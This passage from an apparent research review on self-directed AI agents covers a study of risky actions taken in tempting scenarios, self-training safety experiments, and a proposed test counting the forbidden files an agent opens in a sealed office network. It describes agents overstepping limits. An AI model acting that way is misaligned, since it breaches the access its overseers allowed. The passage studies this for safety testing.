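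Each scenario in the study assigned the agent a role and a problem and let it choose only how to respond, so the study did not test self-set goals. The 20.9% rate comes from scenarios built to tempt the agent and should not be read as a rate for everyday work. The results still suggest that approving an agent's goal leaves much of the risk in place. Based on the persona results, a designer who gives a self-directed agent a bold, adventurous persona to encourage exploration may also get more risky actions.

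### The missing experiments

We found few experiments from 2025 and 2026 on unsafe self-set tasks or on filters for them. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) comes close. It tests models before and after Absolute Zero training, in which they practise on tasks they set themselves, using standard safety tests such as the 21,000 examples in SALAD-Bench. This can show whether self-training changes a model's safety, but not how many of the self-set tasks were unsafe or whether a filter would have caught them.

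Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a suitable test in 2020 called *selective discovery*. The researcher gives a search program a list of wanted outcomes and a list of unwanted ones. The program has to find good solutions for everything on the first list without ever finding one for anything on the second. In a simpler version, it has to discover as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes a robot into a wall.

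Researchers could run the same test on a language-model agent in a sealed copy of an office network that contains some files it must not open. They would let it set its own goals with and without a filter, then count the different useful things it achieved and the forbidden files it opened. They would need both counts because an agent that never proposes a goal would open no forbidden files.
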